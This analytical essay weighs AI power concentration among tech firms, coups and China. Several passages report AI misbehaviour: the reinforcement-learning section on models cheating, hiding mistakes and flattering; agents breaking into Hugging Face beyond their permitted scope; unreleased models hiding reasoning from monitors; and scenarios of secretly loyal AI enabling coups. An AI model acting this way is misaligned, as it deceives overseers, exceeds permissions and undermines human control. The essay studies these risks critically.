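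In programming, where companies have adopted AI most widely, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). One possible reason for gaps like this is that people make AI's good answers worse, as they apparently did in Merali's experiment. On analytical tasks, the best models scored above 6 out of 7 working alone, but people using them scored about 4.3, no better than people using weaker models. If people are making the answers worse, companies might get more from AI by taking them out of the process, which would raise productivity in the way Acemoglu fears.

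The bubble claim has held up better than the claim about uses. In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to global financial risks, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank also said that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

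The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Russell's Teapot* argues that the whole cycle of overinvestment rests on claims that superintelligence is near. But investors could lose money even if those claims are right. If several labs build equally good systems and compete on price, most of the benefit will go to customers. In the nineteenth century, railway investors lost fortunes on lines that carried passengers for decades afterwards. A crash would therefore be weak evidence of what AI can do. It might well concentrate AI power further, since a lab that ran out of money would probably need a richer company to rescue it.

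### Distorted or superintelligent?

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) accepts that capabilities are developing fast, but he now suspects that labs are building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence.

Acemoglu blames the imperfect measures that labs use in reinforcement learning, such as user approval or the number of simple tasks a model completes. A model can learn to raise its score by cheating, hiding mistakes or flattering people. Labs also adjust the whole model each time they train it for a new kind of work, instead of leaving that work to a specialised system. He thinks each new skill may damage the model's performance elsewhere in unpredictable ways, though he says it is impossible to know for sure.

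His main example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. One agent's reasoning log recorded that the attack was outside its permitted scope, followed by "However task impossible, peers doing it." Anthropic similarly attributed its own models' breaches to "recklessness" in pursuit of a task. Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. He compares today's models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes.

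Gans answers that an AI system can be "super AND distorted". AI safety researchers have traditionally feared a very capable system that pursues a badly chosen goal. Gans mentions philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that does enormous harm because its only goal is to make paperclips. Gans himself is fairly relaxed about the risks, because societies have learned to manage people "with all their distortions".

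Gans is right that the two are compatible, and more capable AI has more need of controls. Acemoglu's other prediction is more distinctive: Gans quotes him as calling today's AI "a brittle house of cards" that is more likely to collapse as people demand more of it. If each new skill seriously damaged the others, we would expect general models to struggle with mixed work, but scores on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly. The mathematical results are less of a problem for him, because a proof that a computer can check is a very good measure of success, and a model can't produce one by telling people what they want to hear.

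The essay gives another reason to hold companies responsible, because people in the labs choose the measures. It also weakens the idea that lab leaders have the most power. They can decide what they want AI to do, but they don't fully control what it does if their agents attack other companies without permission.

### Present harms and later ones

The blogger Scott Alexander made an older objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*. Acemoglu had written in the Washington Post that people should recognise the harm AI was already doing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Alexander replied that present harms don't disprove later ones. Climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, but nobody concludes that it can't cause famine by 2100. He also thought the evidence of present harm was weak, because a paper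 Acemoglu co-wrote found no detectable effect of AI on employment across whole occupations or industries.

The argument that Alexander criticised is still common. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that talk of apocalypse or redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. This may be true of public attention, but it has no bearing on whether the later dangers are real, since executives can profit from a correct warning.

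Acemoglu makes a better argument in a 2024 essay in the Oman Observer. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040. In 2039, AI will be almost that capable, but it will still be controlled by people, at a company Acemoglu calls Corporation X. They could use their AI to destroy democracy, or damage it unintentionally by enriching their shareholders until inequality became extreme. This danger would come before AGI, so making AGI safe wouldn't remove it. Acemoglu doesn't expect a rival Corporation Y to help much, because competition could make both companies more ruthless.

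This answers Alexander's complaint that Acemoglu had no argument, and it doesn't depend on AI being overrated. But Acemoglu says the people in control could be a government, a consortium or a corporation, and picks a corporation "to simplify the discussion". The argument works just as well with a government. It also shows only that human misuse would come first, not that it would be the greater danger.

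### Which arguments survive very capable AI

| Reason for putting firms first | If AI becomes very capable |
|---|---|
| Everyone needs the owners' chips and data centres | Stronger, as long as compute stays scarce |
| Automation moves income from workers to owners | Stronger, because AI can replace more people |
| Lab leaders decide what AI is for | Stronger if they can control their systems; otherwise it fails |
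| Companies can steer people who ask AI for advice | Survives, and matters more as people delegate more decisions |
| Employers and agencies impose faulty systems on people who can't refuse | Partly survives; the systems may make fewer mistakes, but people still can't refuse |
| So-so automation hurts workers without raising output much | Mostly fails, though workers could still lose from automation that works well |
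| Talk of AGI is mainly hype, so people can ignore dangers that depend on it | Fails |

Most of the case for fearing companies holds even if AI is not overrated, and some of it gets stronger. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in August that liberal democracy could not last if 50 to 70% of people became jobless and felt dispensable. Job losses on that scale are a danger only if AI works very well.

The case for fearing companies is stronger than the case for ranking them first. Very capable AI would help governments as well as firms, and it could make a coup easier. People who expect mediocre AI can rank firms first almost by default, but those who expect very capable AI have to explain why a state with an army, a police force and the power to tax would let a company control the world's most important technology.

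## Why coups get little weight

Critics of big tech often talk about coups. Simon Johnson has written about a "quiet coup" and Zuboff about an "epistemic coup", and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, called her 2024 book *The Tech Coup*. All three use the word to mean that companies gained power while the government stayed in office, rather than in its usual sense of an illegal seizure of state power by a small group.

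These critics say much less about coups in the usual sense, although some researchers expect AI to make such coups far easier, even in countries that have never had one. Whether the critics are right depends partly on whether companies or governments are more powerful, and several events in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about that.

### Coups without soldiers

Johnson was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2007 and 2008. In The Atlantic's *The Quiet Coup* (2009), he argued that bankers had captured the American government, much as tycoons had done in countries that came to the IMF for loans. Finance never earned more than 16% of American corporate profits between 1973 and 1985, but its share reached 41% in the 2000s. Bankers moved in and out of top government jobs, and officials came to believe that whatever was good for Wall Street was good for the country.

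Johnson described three ways people gain and use power. In what he called "a primitive political system", they use violence, including military coups. In many emerging markets they use bribes, and in the United States they rely mostly on shared beliefs. This account is an early version of the vision oligarchy, and it may explain why coups hardly appear in his work on AI, since he seems to regard them as something rich democracies have left behind.

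But business isn't always in charge in Johnson's examples. When a country runs out of money, its government can't rescue every tycoon, so it has to choose. Johnson wrote that the IMF would hold back a loan to Russia until Vladimir Putin was ready to be tough on some of his friends. An oligarch whom a president can ruin has much less power than the bankers Johnson described in Washington.

Zuboff (2021), in *The Coup We Are Not Talking About*, divided the epistemic coup into four stages:

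1. Companies claim people's lives as free raw material and treat the resulting data as their own property.
2. A gap opens between what people can know and what companies can know about them.
3. Algorithms spread false information and aim it at particular people because this is profitable, and people stop agreeing on basic facts.
4. Private computer systems replace democratic government.

She thought the United States had reached the third stage. In her 2019 book she had called the whole process a "coup from above", meaning that it overthrew the people rather than the state.

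The 2021 essay appeared three weeks after Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. Zuboff called the attack Trump's "attempted political coup", blamed it largely on the epistemic coup, and described Zuckerberg as an accessory. After President Biden said that democracy had prevailed, Zuboff replied that it would remain under the highest level of threat until people defeated surveillance capitalism's "other coup". Of the critics discussed here, she comes closest to explicitly ranking the two dangers, and she treats the companies as the greater one.

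Her explanation of the Capitol attack is incomplete, because people attempted plenty of coups before social media existed. She also says little about why this one failed. Judges, state election officials and Vice President Mike Pence refused to help Trump stay in office. Researchers who worry about AI and coups mainly fear losing the protection that such refusals provide.

Schaake objects that technology companies have taken over work that governments used to do, such as defending countries against cyberattacks, and that elected politicians let them.

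| Use of "coup" | Who gains power | What happens to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's quiet coup | Bankers | Stays in office and serves the industry |
| Zuboff's epistemic coup | Companies that collect personal data | Stays in office while private systems decide more and more |
| Schaake's tech coup | Companies that do the state's work | Stays in office but depends on the companies |
| The usual meaning | A small group, often soldiers or the head of government | Falls, or its leader escapes the legal limits on power |

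Voters could in theory undo what Johnson, Zuboff and Schaake describe by electing people who would pass different laws. A successful coup takes that option away, which is a good reason to keep a separate word for it.

### Corporation X

Acemoglu came closer to the usual meaning in 2024 with Corporation X, an imaginary company that controls AI a year before AGI arrives. People must still be in control at that point because of how he defines T, the date of arrival. If AI started to act on its own before AGI, T would be that earlier day.

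In the Oman Observer essay, Acemoglu says that if Corporation X wanted to destroy democracy, "it could do so", but he doesn't explain how the company would get past the police, the courts and the army. He turns almost at once to the damage the company could do unintentionally by enriching its shareholders, which he considers probably a worse problem. He thinks social media has already harmed democracy without anyone intending it.

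He doesn't say why he stresses the unintended version, but his argument suggests some reasons. It can happen even if no one in charge wants to end democracy. Suppose five companies have such AI, and the head of each has a 2% chance of wanting to end democracy. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10%. But all five will have aims that don't fully match democracy's, which Acemoglu calls inevitable. The unintended version also needs a new remedy, because coups are already illegal but no law stops a company from making its owners so rich that it harms democracy.

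However, people would probably have more time to respond to an unintended decline than to a deliberate takeover. Voters could still demand taxes or new rules as inequality rose, but they might get no such chance after a takeover. Acemoglu's emphasis therefore makes more sense if he is ranking dangers by how likely they are than by how bad they would be.

He ends by calling for stronger institutions to rein in technology companies, and also for democratic and civic action to hold governments accountable if they control AI.

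### Four possible reasons

The critics rarely discuss coups, so they rarely explain why they give them little weight. They do state four beliefs that would justify doing so, but readers have to infer what each belief implies about coups.

One reason critics give coups little weight is a belief that democracies more often decline in other ways. Acemoglu said in *Nobel Laureate* (2024), the text of a speech to the Atlantic Council, that democracies most commonly decline when voters elect authoritarian leaders, who then clamp down on the media, dissent and the opposition. People who worry about AI and coups accept much of this. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing a career, says that mature democracies almost never have coups.

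This record is a good reason to expect few coups while the conditions behind it last. But it suggests that elected leaders are the main danger, and it doesn't support putting companies first. Acemoglu's own theory also explains how the record could mislead. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), he and James Robinson modelled a rich elite that overthrows a democracy, roughly, when democracy would cost it more than a coup would. For example, an elite that expects to lose $50 billion to taxes won't attempt a coup that would cost $80 billion. If AI reduced the cost of the coup to $30 billion, the elite would have a reason to try.

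Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply to AI another of Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas, that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its people to control and one too weak to govern. Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could push a country out on either side, by giving officials much better tools for surveillance and control, or by making private groups with AGI so capable that the state loses its legitimacy. So someone could accept Acemoglu's general theory of liberty and still fear the state as much as companies.

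Some critics also believe that AGI is unlikely or a long way off, which would make coups that depend on it unlikely too. The inference is sound, but AI's progress since 2024 has made the belief much harder to defend.

Many critics also think that companies already get most of what they want from the state. Owners who can win favourable laws by lobbying have little reason to risk prison by seizing power. But even if that were true of every owner, we couldn't infer from it what a president or a general might do. It also isn't fully true of owners, since Congress refused to pass the law AI companies most wanted.

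Finally, some critics think the harms AI already causes should be addressed first. Acemoglu ended his 2024 essay by asking for more attention to "the more immediate risks". But as Scott Alexander pointed out, present harms don't rule out later ones.

### When nobody has to obey

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue the opposite in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and that all of these people can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that protection.

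Suppose a president needs 20 commanders to obey an illegal order, and each has an 80% chance of obeying, whatever the others decide. All 20 will obey only about 1% of the time. If AI systems loyal to the president replace 15 of them, only five people have to agree, and the chance rises to 33%. Real commanders watch each other and may join whichever side they expect to win, which is partly why a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, as long as they kept other forces from intervening. Even so, replacing commanders with loyal AI systems leaves fewer people who can refuse.

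Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make this possible:

- **Singular loyalty.** Institutions could replace their staff with AI that obeys one leader. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival quickly buys robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict.
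- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could order its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to that person. Those systems could do the same to their successors, until some of them ended up in the army.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into military systems.

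They think the people most likely to stage such a coup are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. That list includes the executives whom critics of big tech fear, so someone could consistently believe that companies are the main danger and that they might stage a coup. That possibility would also fill the gap in Acemoglu's argument, because Corporation X could get past the army by supplying it.

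All three possibilities require AI much more capable than anything available when Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published their report in April 2025, as they say themselves. Two also require armies or governments to depend on AI for important work. Soldiers and lawmakers have strong reasons to insist on safeguards first. Davidson and his colleagues acknowledge that military AI would face a lot of scrutiny, but they argue that competition with another country could lead an army to hurry, and that secret loyalties could be very difficult to find.

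A more recent objection is that labs have trouble controlling their own systems, so a president would be foolish to launch a coup with robots that might ignore orders. The three researchers agree that obviously disobedient AI would deter people from attempting a coup. But AI that only seemed loyal could help somebody seize power and then take it for itself.

Antimonopoly writers would like some of their remedies. They want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and they want labs to share their most capable systems with several independent groups. But they also advise governments not to merge AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Critics who want more public ownership of AI would need to answer this advice, because a public lab might weaken Google while giving a president the kind of exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

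### Power without a coup

Hadshar has since put more emphasis on slower changes. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she said that a small elite could end up making the important decisions without any coup. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big tech companies, so everyone on the ballot approves of what the companies are doing. Hardly anyone has a job, and voters pick whoever offers the best government handouts, while a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment.

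Much of that story matches what AI Now's researchers argue. Hadshar also adds to Kurz's and Winters's accounts of how wealth becomes political power, because she expects AI to let money buy much more than it does now. Today a billionaire who wants more done has to find skilled people willing to do it, and large organisations are hard to manage. AI would remove most of these limits, since an owner could pay for more computing and run more copies of the AI.

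80,000 Hours also notes that governments currently have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax instead, officials would have less reason to care what happened to everyone else. The guide illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems come to draft and evaluate most government proposals. By 2035, its executives and those of another company don't need to seize control of the government's AI council, although they could.

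The two sides still disagree about how much depends on better AI. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. AI Now's researchers think that would be bad enough. Hadshar also said that, if she had to choose, she would worry more about powerful people deliberately concentrating power than about economic forces doing so on their own. Acemoglu puts more emphasis on unintended concentration.

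Her account also makes it harder to choose remedies. A company could secretly build in a way to switch off its AI if officials tried to use it for a coup, but auditors looking for secret loyalties would find and remove this safeguard along with any harmful loyalties. Similarly, more government oversight of labs makes a coup by a lab less likely but gives officials more power to abuse.

### Who gives the orders?

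When companies and governments want the same thing, their cooperation doesn't show who is in charge. *AI First*, by Yau, Haugen and colleagues, describes the American data-centre boom as the result of shared state and business interests, and both the president and the companies can fairly claim credit for it. Disputes show much more about who is in charge, because one side usually has to give way.

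#### Musk's cost-cutting office

Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Musk led its work, although nobody had elected him and the Senate had not confirmed him, and the role gave him influence that few private citizens have had inside a modern democracy. DOGE's staff gained access to computer systems across the government, including some that handle payments, and helped dismantle the American foreign aid agency.

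But Musk had this influence only because Trump allowed it. In March, Trump told the cabinet that department heads, rather than Musk, would decide on staff cuts. Musk left in May. When the two men quarrelled in June, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. In November, the government's personnel director said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

Trump didn't carry out the threat to the contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA couldn't do without most of them. So Musk's wealth helped him get a position that a president could take away, but his company supplied something the government couldn't easily replace. This fits AI Now's theory of power better than a theory based on wealth. The evidence would be stronger if officials had seriously tried to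 replace SpaceX and failed, or if they had found another supplier and still felt unable to drop SpaceX.

#### Federal stakes in suppliers

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, argues in *The Big AI State* (2026) that Trump's AI policy is not mainly deregulation. He describes a government that leases out public land for data centres, finances exports of American AI and buys shares in suppliers. In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. A month earlier the Pentagon had bought 15% of MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and become its largest shareholder.

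The government asked for surprisingly little control in these deals. It got no seats on Intel's board, and Tierney (2025), in *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, notes that it agreed to vote its shares as Intel's managers direct. The deal also turned conditional grants into permanent capital with no conditions. MP Materials had to give up share buybacks, but in return the Pentagon promised to buy magnets from its new factory at double the market price for ten years.

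Chen thinks officials might still get their way by threatening to sell. That is possible, though selling a tenth of Intel would also lower the value of the government's remaining shares as it sold. Officials also have other ways to apply pressure. Two weeks before the Intel deal, for example, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive resign.

The government's stakes mostly support Chen's view that the state has great economic power, and show that it has so far used little of it to direct companies. They are weaker evidence about big tech, because the government bought stakes in suppliers that needed money, not in Google or Microsoft. To learn who is in charge, we would need to see a company change a major decision, such as where to build a factory or whom to supply, after an official asked it to.

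Chen wants the government to keep this power and use public ownership to benefit workers and the public, through board seats or vetoes. He also asks how publicly owned companies could avoid partisan influence when the presidency changes hands. Anyone who worries about coups would want a good answer before the government takes ownership of any company.

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a better test, because the two sides wanted incompatible things and neither gave way. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts it from a court opinion. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February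 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

Judges have disagreed about whether this was legal. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation under a different law in August. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with the company.

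On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

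Hegseth could hurt Anthropic badly, and the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But he couldn't make it accept his terms, and it was still healthy enough to go public later in the year. The episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies control the government, since officials punished a leading lab for saying no. The idea that the state simply commands companies doesn't fit well either, because Anthropic did refuse and a federal judge took its side.

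How people judge the dispute also depends on which danger worries them more. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that labs write limits into their government contracts, and autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are among the tools that would most help a leader seize power. From their point of view, Anthropic was acting as a check on the state. Someone who mainly fears private power could reply that a company shouldn't decide what an elected government's army may do. Congress could satisfy both sides by passing its own limits on these uses, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

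Hegseth could also remove Claude because other companies make capable models. A much clearer test would come if every leading lab refused the same military use. If the government then gave up, that would be strong evidence that companies have more power than the state. If it took over a lab or forced one to cooperate, and the courts allowed this, we should rank the state first.

#### Models that stay inside the labs

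Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. The article draws on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and people inside and outside the labs were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. One of Anthropic's unreleased models had already helped a company mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years.

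This is an early form of the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned about. It gives a few labs an advantage that nobody elected them to have, even if their leaders never misuse it. It also creates a conflict between two kinds of safety, because keeping a dangerous model inside a company stops criminals from using it but also means that only the company's own people can. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

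Her report also contains some reassuring evidence. The employees were worried enough to talk to a journalist, so the labs still depend on people who might expose a plot. And a model that its developers can't reliably control would be a poor choice for a coup. But some of the models seem to hide their reasoning or make up cover stories for the people monitoring them. Auditors who can't tell why a model acts as it does will also find it hard to tell whom it serves.

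Nobody outside the companies knows how large their lead is. A three-month lead would matter much less than a two-year one, because competitors and government agencies would soon catch up. Independent evaluators could measure the lead if labs had to let them test internal models. Records of who uses those models, and for what, would show whether executives or officials had special access.

The most useful evidence about coups will come from armies. Inspectors could give a military AI system a plainly illegal order from its commander and see whether it refuses. They could repeat the test with illegal orders that seem to come from the head of state or the company that built the system. If the system obeyed any of these orders, the critics would have a good reason to give coups more weight, whether or not the companies were also getting richer.

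## Why foreign rivals get little weight

Critics of big tech write more about China than about coups, but mainly to object to how American companies talk about it. They see the race with China as a story that companies tell to win subsidies and avoid regulation. In its introduction to a collection of essays on industrial policy, the AI Now Institute describes a growing habit of treating big tech companies as "security assets" that governments should strengthen rather than restrain.

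People often conflate three claims: that companies exploit the race, that China isn't racing for AGI, and that China is a lesser threat than the companies. There is plenty of evidence for the first, and the evidence on the second is mixed. But even if both were true, China could still be the greater threat.

### A useful argument since 2018

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer traces how American technology companies soon began to cite the threat of Chinese competition. In 2018 the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg said that if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had been trying to win over the Chinese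 government.

Other companies cited the race with China when asking for public money. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

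The argument appeared in the 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, Meta had spent over $85 million on a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". But the same article says that opponents of SB 1047 also relied widely on ordinary economic arguments, and that national security arguments work better in Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so it would be hard to show that fear of China defeated it.

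OpenAI used China as an argument most heavily in March 2025, when it responded to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, which used the country to argue for every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and freedom to train on copyrighted work. OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes that passage alongside a similar appeal from Google.

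Anthropic and Nvidia also disagree about how America can beat China in AI, and each favors a plan that suits its business. Anthropic supports chip controls, which would hold back some of its competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

The foreign rival can be American as well as Chinese. The AI Now Institute describes how France, Germany and Italy, reportedly under pressure from companies such as Mistral, argued that strict European rules for foundation models would make it harder for Europe to compete. Mistral then made a deal with Microsoft, one of the American companies it was supposed to be competing with.

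Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two research organisations that seem to have influenced President Biden's controls on chip exports. The article criticises the thinking behind those controls, so it goes against its funder's record there. But Coefficient Giving presumably favours some of the safety rules that companies oppose by citing the race. Most of the episodes above are on the public record, so they don't depend on trusting the funder.

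The argument doesn't always succeed. Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws used it in 2025, for example, and still lost badly.

### A threat can be both exaggerated and real

In the late 1950s, American politicians and defence companies warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was well ahead. The warnings helped to sell missiles. But the Soviet Union was a dictatorship with nuclear weapons, and in 1962 it put some of them in Cuba. Someone could have been right about who profited from the warnings and still have badly underestimated the Soviet Union.

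The same applies to the people who now warn about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. He then started a hedge fund, now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, that invests in the kinds of companies that would build them. He may have exaggerated the danger for profit, or invested that way because he believed what he had written. Either way, we can infer very little from his fund about what the Chinese government will do.

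Abiri criticises the lobbying but accepts that AI creates real security problems. He argues that removing safety rules would solve them only if three things were true: a lead gained by moving faster would last, the rules slow companies down a lot, and the extra speed would add more to security than the lost safety took away. He doubts all three. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If competitors catch up that quickly, a country gains little by giving up a safety rule to get a few months ahead.

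This is a good argument against deregulation, but it doesn't address whether a Chinese government with better AI would be more dangerous than Google. It still offers some reassurance to people who fear China, because a Chinese lead might not last either.

### Is China racing for AGI?

Most of the evidence that China isn't racing to build AGI comes from official plans, mainly the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, announced in August 2025. The *Opinions of the State Council* (2025) that launched it call for the "broad and deep integration" of AI into the economy and society, and according to Transformer they don't mention AGI or superintelligence. The targets are about adoption. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists them as over 70% adoption of new AI applications by 2027, over 90% by 2030, and an "intelligent economy and society"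 by 2035.

China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, cautiously promises to "explore development paths" for general AI. The country's planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Countries benefited from those technologies by using them widely, and having them first didn't give anyone permanent control. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may not mean a machine that can do everything a person can.

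Chinese AI developers also appear to spend less than American ones. The Chinese lab Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan argues in *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines instead of on spending. *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026) reports that the city of Beijing aims to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing in the second half of 2026. If officials measure this in the usual way, it is roughly what 50,000 of Nvidia's 2022 chips could do. xAI's first large data centre had about twice that many chips in 2024.

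Simon Johnson's figures seem to show an even larger American lead. He told F&D in 2025 that 95% of the money going into AI development was being spent in the United States, 3% in Europe and 2% in the rest of the world. But he added that the calculation left out China, because nobody knew how much it spent. If China spends $20 for every $100 spent outside China, America's share falls to 79%. China would have to spend $90 to bring that share down to half, which seems unlikely, but figures that exclude China, the main competitor, can't show that it is far behind.

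This evidence has other limits. Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition, since American export controls stop Chinese labs from buying the best ones. Figures for money raised from investors also leave out state support. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, the AI+ plan calls for state capital, government financial support, and more computing power, data and skilled people.

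The language has changed since then too. In *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong writer says the Communist Party's main theoretical journal warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The journal article may not represent official policy, and it contained no call to slow down. Zhipu says it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet the idea of AI far beyond human ability.

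Critics were probably right, when they first said it, that the Chinese government wasn't running a national project to build AGI. But some Chinese companies are trying to build it, and the government could decide to back them. A government can also use AI for control without having AGI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as focused on widespread use of AI that they can "monitor and steer" throughout the economy. If they succeed, a small group will gain a great deal of power over 1.4 billion people, even if no one has won a race to AGI.

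### What the critics do say about China

These critics do discuss China. In her 2019 book, Zuboff describes the Chinese social credit system, which uses data on people and companies to reward and punish behaviour. She treats it as a warning of what the United States could become if its government adopted the methods of surveillance capitalism, as in her later fusion scenarios. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson describe how the Chinese government uses digital technology to censor and watch people. Acemoglu also rejects competition with China as a reason to trust the labs.

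These passages use China as an example of what technology can do, or as an excuse that American companies make. They don't compare the danger of China dominating other countries with the danger from the companies, so they don't justify ranking one above the other.

Antimonopoly writers have a better answer to people who want to keep American companies large so that they can beat China. AI Now's researchers quote President Biden's 2021 order on competition, which held that powerful foreign monopolies do not justify tolerating monopolies at home. Several competing companies may well serve a country better than one the government protects. Someone who accepts this could make beating China their top priority and still want to break up Google. But it is less clear that smaller companies could afford the data centres needed to stay ahead.

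### The case for ranking China first

People who most fear China usually start with the Chinese Communist Party's power to give orders. The party controls the government, the courts and the army, and no company can vote it out or sue it with much hope of winning. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in mid-2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. They also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could invest in AI startups. In April, the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders.

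American officials can also give AI companies orders. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government relaxed the rules. But American companies can challenge orders in court, and Anthropic won part of its case against a separate Pentagon order. Americans can also vote for a different president. A Chinese lab has much weaker protection if it refuses an order. This difference supports ranking the Chinese state above Chinese companies as a concentrator of AI power, but it doesn't by itself show that the Chinese state threatens people in other countries more than American companies do.

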